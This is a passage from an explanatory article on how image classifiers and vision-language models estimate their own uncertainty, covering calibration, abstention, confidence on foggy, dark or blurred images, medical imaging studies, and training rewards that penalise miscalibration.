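Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- *Noise* is the ambiguity in the input that no model could resolve.
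- *Approximation error* arises when the model is too simple to find the best answers.
- *Ranking error* is the accuracy lost because the confidence scores put inputs in the wrong order.
- *Statistical error* comes from the limited number of test examples.
- *Remaining slack* covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

With constant confidence, the ranking error in the example is 99 − 96.1 = 2.9 points, and the noise among the answered images is 3.9 points. There is no approximation error, because the classifier gives the best answers. The terms add up to 6.8 points, but the actual gap is 3.9, because answering low-resolution images adds to both ranking error and noise. Declining those images removes the ranking error and reduces the noise to 1 point.

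So the terms set an upper limit on the gap and can't be read as shares of it. A large gap also doesn't necessarily mean the confidence scores are poor, because even perfect scores leave a large gap if a question has no clear answer. Rabanser and Papernot measured the average gap over all levels of coverage for a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. It was 0.018 on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

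### Why rescaling barely helps

Most recalibration methods apply one function to every confidence score. If that function is strictly increasing, the answers stay in the same order, so at any coverage the system declines the same inputs as before.

The constant-confidence classifier is an extreme case because it gives every image the same score, 0.961. Any function g, even one that can reverse the order of scores, turns this into a single number, g(0.961), while the true probability is 0.99 for sharp images and 0.70 for low-resolution ones. The best single value is 0.961 itself, so no function of the score can bring the Brier score below 0.0375 or the AUROC above 0.50. Improving on these limits requires another input, such as image quality or the network's internal features.

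Temperature scaling can't change the order if there are two classes. With three or more, it can, because it affects a confidence score differently depending on how the remaining probability is spread. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two images and these logits:

| | Logits | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Image 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

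Image 1 has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1, but image 2 does at a temperature of 3. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals are very rare, because two confidence scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. But that doesn't show reversals are rare, because the two images stay in reversed order at every temperature above the one where their scores are equal. How often reversals happen has to be measured. One earlier study that Rabanser and Papernot cite found that temperature scaling improved selective prediction, while another argued that calibration can make it worse. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that temperature scaling can improve the order modestly, but not enough to close the gap.

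Some recalibration methods make confidence scores worse at ranking answers. *Histogram binning* sorts scores into a small number of bins and gives every answer in a bin the same score. This can improve calibration, but the system then has to choose at random among answers in the same bin. Earlier work found that binning consistently lowered the AUROC, as did two methods that adjust each class's logits separately.

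### Using the network's features

Rabanser and Papernot tested four kinds of confidence score on CIFAR-100, using three networks of different sizes. Compared with ordinary softmax confidence, temperature scaling improved calibration but did not narrow the gap to ideal abstention. *Self-adaptive training*, which revises the labels of uncertain images during training, slightly improved both. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most.

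They conclude that only "richer, feature-aware calibrators" substantially improve the order of the answers. That description doesn't quite fit these tests. A feature-aware calibrator uses the features of a finished network, but self-adaptive training changes the network itself and an ensemble averages several networks.

A further experiment comes closer. They trained a medium-sized network, ResNet-18, on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to fit a small loss predictor. It received the 512 features from the layer just before the output and predicted whether the network's answer would be wrong. They then measured how its advantage over the network's own confidence changed during training:

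| Confidence score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Near zero | Large gain | Larger gain |
| Temperature scaling | Near zero | Large gain | Larger gain |
| Self-adaptive training | Near zero | Near zero | Some gain |
| Ensemble | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

An estimator could beat ordinary softmax confidence simply by correcting overconfidence. Temperature scaling should remove most of that overconfidence, so the large advantage that remained on CIFAR-100 probably came from groups of images that the features distinguished but the confidence didn't. If so, the network kept information about its errors up to the last layer, but its confidence didn't reflect it. Kläs describes a different failure, in which model building removes the information. The CIFAR-100 result also differs from that of the uncertainty head on ImageNet, which predicted errors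 no better than the classifier's own probabilities.

The experiment doesn't show what this information is. It could concern image quality, unusual objects or pairs of similar classes. The experiment also measured only how much the advantage changed after the first pass through the training data, so a value near zero doesn't rule out a constant advantage. Rabanser and Papernot didn't report how well a system would do if it used the loss predictor to decide when to abstain.

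They connect the two questions with a formula derived from the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues:

ranking error ≤ √(2 × largest advantage).

This limit can fail at low coverage. Suppose a classifier is always right on 1% of images and right 60% of the time on the rest, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.604. A loss predictor that can identify the easy images has an advantage of 0.0016, so the formula limits the ranking error to 0.056. But if the system answers only 1% of images and chooses them at random, its accuracy is 0.396 lower than if it chose the easy ones. The proof omits a division by the coverage c. The corrected limit, √(2 × advantage / c), holds if the loss predictor can identify the true error rates. A small advantage is therefore reassuring for a system that answers most inputs, but much less reassuring for one that answers only a few.

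Rabanser and Papernot also tested CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage such as blur, noise and fog. The gap widened as the damage became more severe. But each test set had a single level of severity, so the experiment measured how well confidence ranked images damaged to about the same degree. It did not test whether the networks gave damaged images lower confidence than clean ones.

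## Do today's more accurate models recognise poor inputs better or worse?

Comparisons of many image classifiers don't show that the most accurate models give the worst uncertainty estimates. We would expect that pattern if models became more accurate by discarding information about input quality.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reports that, among 180 image classifiers from 16 families of related networks, some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated. Several researchers had concluded that higher accuracy tends to come with worse calibration, after Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were overconfident. One of the accurate, well-calibrated families was the vision transformer, which uses a design first developed for language. Training on far more data didn't harm calibration either.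 For one network, increasing the number of images in the first stage of training from 1.3 million to 300 million raised accuracy and left the calibration error at about 0.018.

Within most families, though, the larger and more accurate networks had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary photographs. On photographs with artificial damage such as blur and pixelation, the larger networks were better calibrated in most families.

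Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* and found almost no overall correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Within each model family the correlation was usually strong, but its direction varied. In the DLA family, larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated but better at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence. In the XCiT family, larger networks were better calibrated but worse at this ranking.

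The ranking can matter more than accuracy when a system is allowed to decline inputs. One of the networks, EfficientNet-V2-XL, was more accurate overall than a small vision transformer, but it couldn't reach 95% accuracy on the images it answered, however many it declined. The transformer exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the images.

Newer comparisons don't settle whether more accurate models recognise poor inputs better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that higher accuracy now goes with worse calibration on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a recent design, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, while a vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. However, the worse calibration came from underconfidence. If Kläs's argument is right, a network that has lost information about image quality should be too confident on poor images and not confident enough on good ones.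 If a network is underconfident on everything, temperature scaling can correct much of the error.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Across 22 combinations of model and task set, Brier score and log loss generally improved as the robots succeeded more often. Calibration error improved clearly for only two of the four models.

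Part of the improvement in Brier score comes from higher accuracy alone. Even if a model gives every answer the same calibrated confidence, raising its accuracy from 90% to 99% improves the score from 0.09 to 0.0099.

For one family of networks, Minderer and colleagues could make the correlation between accuracy and calibration error positive or negative by changing the number of bins used to calculate calibration error. With more bins, each contains fewer images, so its measured accuracy varies more by chance. This inflates the calibration error, more so for less accurate networks.

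### Why comparing models doesn't isolate a technique

Even a reliable correlation across models wouldn't show whether a particular technique trades good uncertainty estimates for accuracy. Suppose a technique raises accuracy by 1 percentage point and lowers the AUROC for right versus wrong answers by 0.10. Engineers apply it to an older network and to a newer one that is better in every way:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
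|---|---|---|
| Older | 94% | 0.70 |
| Older, with the technique | 95% | 0.60 |
| Newer | 97% | 0.90 |
| Newer, with the technique | 98% | 0.80 |

The technique made the uncertainty estimates worse both times. Across the four networks, more accurate networks still tend to have better estimates (accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of 0.71) because of other differences between the old and new networks.

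To test several training methods fairly, Galil and colleagues compared networks that differed only in the method used. The most helpful was *distillation*, in which a network learns to reproduce the probabilities of another network, its teacher. Distillation nearly always improved the AUROC, and it improved calibration more than the other methods did.

Distillation may help because a teacher's probabilities vary from image to image. A teacher might give the label "stop sign" a probability of 0.99 for a sharp image and 0.70 for a blurred one, whereas label smoothing softens both labels equally. But distillation helped even when the teacher's uncertainty estimates were much worse than the student's, so this can't be the whole explanation, and Galil and colleagues leave the cause open.

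Some of the students were smaller versions of their teachers, made by removing parts of the network, and they gave better uncertainty estimates than the originals. Simplifying a model therefore doesn't have to make its uncertainty estimates worse, at least if it is also trained to copy good probabilities.

Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most networks, whereas Rabanser and Papernot found little benefit for ranking. The improvement was mainly in networks that needed a temperature below 1, which makes them more confident. When networks needed a temperature above 1, scaling tended to make their ranking worse.

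These matched comparisons used ordinary ImageNet photographs. They show how a technique changes confidence overall, but not whether the change is related to blur, unusual objects or similar classes.

### Confidence when the picture disappears

Tests on damaged images are closer to Kläs's example. Minderer and colleagues found that the calibration of vision transformers and one other recent design worsened only slowly as the damage increased, and that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more in practice. If a calibrated network's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell by 30 percentage points, its calibration error would rise to at least 0.30. A much smaller rise means that its confidence fell too. So some accurate classifiers become less confident on poor inputs, even though nobody trained them to report input quality.

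Small *vision-language models*, which answer written questions about images, have done much worse. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested five of these models, each with 2 to 5 billion parameters, on 1,000 photographs with artificial fog added. The models had to identify the object inside a red box from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

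The amount of fog depends on the visibility V, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. For an object at distance z, the share of its light that reaches the camera is

t = e^(−3.912 z / V).

The typical scene was about 14 metres deep. When visibility is 55 metres, 37% of the light from an object at that distance gets through the fog. When visibility is 14 metres, 2% gets through, and at a visibility of 1.95 metres, the thickest fog in the study, practically none does.

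Fauzan and Surya measured confidence in two ways. *Token confidence* came from the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, rescaled to add up to 1. *Stated confidence* was a number from 0 to 100 that the model wrote after its answer. In a separate version of the question, they added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide".

Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres, depending on the model. In the thickest fog, accuracy was at chance, but four of the five models still had an average token confidence between 0.68 and 0.84 and a stated confidence between 0.61 and 1.00. Their confidence hadn't fallen halfway to chance even at 1.95 metres, a visibility at least 6.2 times lower than the one at which their accuracy had. The fifth model was underconfident from the start, and its token confidence fell with its accuracy.

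The models used the "too unclear" option at about the right time. As fog thickened, the rate at which they chose it reached its halfway point slightly before accuracy did. Information about visibility must therefore have reached the output, which counts against Kläs's second step for these models. However, that information didn't affect their confidence when they had to name an object.

The wording of the fifth option mattered, however, because one model started to choose it too late when it said only "I don't know". The explicit option may help because it directs the model to judge the picture instead of the object. It also gives only a yes or no, and a model that abstains more often as the fog thickens may still abstain on the wrong images within one level of fog.

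A standard test would not have revealed the problem. The five severities of fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged images, correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. At those levels, the models' accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of their accuracy on clear images. The exact distances depend on software that estimated the depth of each scene, but if it misjudged all the depths by the same factor, the 6.2 would not change.

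### Darkness, blur and low resolution

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 photographs of food. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways that imitated phone-camera faults, each at three strengths. Token confidence here means the average probability the model assigned to the words, or parts of words, in its answer. The table shows some of the results for one model, Qwen2-VL.

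| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrunk to 15% and enlarged | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In severe darkness, accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, while stated confidence fell by 2.9 points and token confidence by 5.7. The other model, SmolVLM, got 42% of the darkest images right, and its token confidence separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance (0.54).

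Ferdous concludes from the other rows that the model has useful information about its own errors that it doesn't express in words, but the evidence is thin. The AUROC of 0.92 depends on a single wrong answer, since the model was 99% accurate on 100 images. The values for blur, low resolution and moderate darkness depend on seven or eight wrong answers. Only severe darkness produced many errors (78), and token confidence did poorly there.

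Kläs's example of damage is low resolution. In this study, low resolution reduced accuracy by only 7 points, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when resolution is low enough to cause many errors.

Temperature scaling increased calibration error in severe darkness, where it was already highest. Ferdous fitted the temperature on undamaged photographs, where the model was underconfident, so the correction raised confidence everywhere, including where it was already far too high. Calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on undamaged photographs but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe darkness.

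Larger models had similar trouble in an earlier test. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) reports that the stated confidence of three vision-language models didn't fall when more severe image damage reduced their accuracy. The models sometimes refused to answer, especially when an image was badly out of focus, and these refusals improved calibration. In fog, abstention was also a better signal than the confidence given with an answer.

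Token confidence isn't always better than stated confidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer and larger relative of the model in the table, had a nearly constant token confidence of 0.999 on a standard set of questions about images.

Very dark or foggy pictures may also be unlike anything in the training data, which could explain part of the failure. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on artificial data with two classes. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data, but none of the four based on neural networks gave uncertainties that consistently rose for inputs far from the training data. Good calibration on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on very dark or foggy ones.

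These studies show that a model can answer accurately on clear images and remain confident when the image is useless. None of them tested the most capable vision-language models of 2026, so they don't show whether those models still do this.

### Poor images in medicine

Artificial fog is easy to measure, but doctors have to deal with real photographs that are blurred, badly lit or partly obscured. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2019), in *DR|GRADUATE*, trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. The network produces a point on this scale and a spread σ². A bell curve around the point gives the probability of each grade, and the spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. The training loss was

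0.7 × log loss + 0.3 × σ².

As in mean-and-variance regression, the loss includes a penalty on wide spreads, so the network can't use one for every image.

The model's uncertainty was higher for poor photographs in all three collections that had quality labels. In one of them, it averaged 0.75 for poor images and 0.30 for good ones. The gap was smaller in a collection of 18 pairs, where many of the poor images were still good enough for a diagnosis. The uncertainty was also useful for deciding which cases to give to a doctor. On a large test set, the model's agreement with human grades was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Removing the most uncertain quarter of the images raised it to about 0.80.

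Adding blur raised the network's uncertainty, but lowering the contrast had no clear effect. Araújo and colleagues suggest that the network had become robust to contrast because its training included images with altered brightness and contrast. If so, there was no reason for its uncertainty to rise. But the test measured only the uncertainty, so it can't rule out that the grades got worse while the uncertainty stayed the same.

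In *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control*, Wundram, Fischer and colleagues (2024) studied networks that trace blood vessels in retinal photographs. They scored each tracing by its overlap with one made by hand, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Each method also predicted the scores of its own tracings. The table shows three of the five methods.

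| Method | Average overlap | Average error in predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.913 | 0.072 |
| PHiSeg, which draws many plausible tracings | 0.888 | 0.027 |
| Averaging over altered copies of the image | 0.811 | 0.025 |

Here the more accurate methods were worse at predicting their own performance. The methods differ in too many ways to conclude that accuracy caused this, but an engineer choosing between them would face a trade-off between accuracy and reliable estimates of performance.

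Most of the badly traced images were of low quality, and all the methods predicted scores less accurately for such images. But for the worst images, PHiSeg gave a wide range of possible scores that consistently included the true one. The training set also contained poor images, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged them.

### Why a quality score isn't enough

Some of the low-quality retinal images still produced good tracings. Wundram and colleagues point out that a quality filter would reject these images and might send patients for unnecessary new scans. Quality affects the chance of error, but so do the image's content and the model that processes it.

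An uncertainty wrapper that measures only input quality has the same limit, because it gives the same estimate to easy and hard images taken in the same conditions.

Sharp images can be hard to classify too. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of network to identify skin diseases in close-up photographs. All five got the same 823 images wrong. If each network's mistakes had been random, all five would have had at most about three in common.

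Six experienced dermatologists then reviewed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They were right on 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. They had trouble with only 18 of the 270 images because of blur or low quality, which is less than a tenth of the difficult images even if all 18 were in that group. In their summary, Cino and colleagues call image quality a "primary driver" of the shared errors, but these numbers better support their later statement that image quality partly explains the errors.

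The team also combined two measures of sharpness into a blur score. One threshold caught 83% of the images the dermatologists had marked as poor, but rejected 37% of the good ones. If 18 in every 270 images are poor, as in the reviewed set, the filter would reject about 93 good images to catch 15 poor ones.

A blur score also can't be read as a probability until someone compares it with a model's actual errors. An uncertainty wrapper makes that comparison by counting the errors in each leaf. Cino and colleagues didn't measure their networks' confidence, so the study can't show whether the networks already had lower confidence on the images they all got wrong.

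A simple check of image quality can still be useful when a model's confidence fails completely. Ferdous recommends one for phones and similar devices because neither kind of confidence gave a warning in severe darkness. If a model gets almost every very dark image wrong, low measured brightness is enough reason to abstain, whatever the image shows.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers often train language models further by having them answer questions and rewarding right answers. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model whose answer has a probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, whatever confidence it states. Stating 0.70 instead of 0.99 for a blurred sign therefore doesn't change its average reward. Log loss at least penalises a classifier for false certainty, but this reward includes no such penalty.

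Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one by subtracting the Brier score. With L equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

R = L − (q − L)².

The average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². It is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. On a low-resolution sign, following the signal with a confidence of 0.70 earns 0.49 on average. Following it with a confidence of 1 earns 0.40, and naming the other sign with a confidence of 0.30, its true probability, earns 0.09.

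Some proper scoring rules would not work here. If the reward subtracted log loss instead, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The model would therefore do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. This is most likely to happen on poor inputs. The Brier version avoids the problem because its best expected reward, p², is never negative.

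Damani and colleagues report that the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while their reward, which takes confidence into account, greatly improved it without reducing accuracy. So the harm came from leaving confidence out of the reward.

Other kinds of training may also inflate stated confidence. *Know What You do Not Know* suggests that models learn confident language because training rewards answers that sound confident. But further training doesn't always have this effect. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) compares the stated confidence of many vision-language models, most of which had calibration errors above 0.25. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason about images at length before answering, were better calibrated, even on two sets of mathematical problems where all the models were about equally accurate. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this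 comparison which part of their training helped.

Neither result covers damaged images. Damani and colleagues used text questions, and *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* uses standard sets of images and problems. A direct test would be to train the same vision-language model with and without the Brier term, then compare how far its accuracy and confidence fall on foggy or dark images.

The Brier term might not be enough if the training data contain few poor images, because the gain from taking quality into account is then small, as it is with log loss. Developers who want a model to be less confident on poor images would probably have to train it on many more of them.
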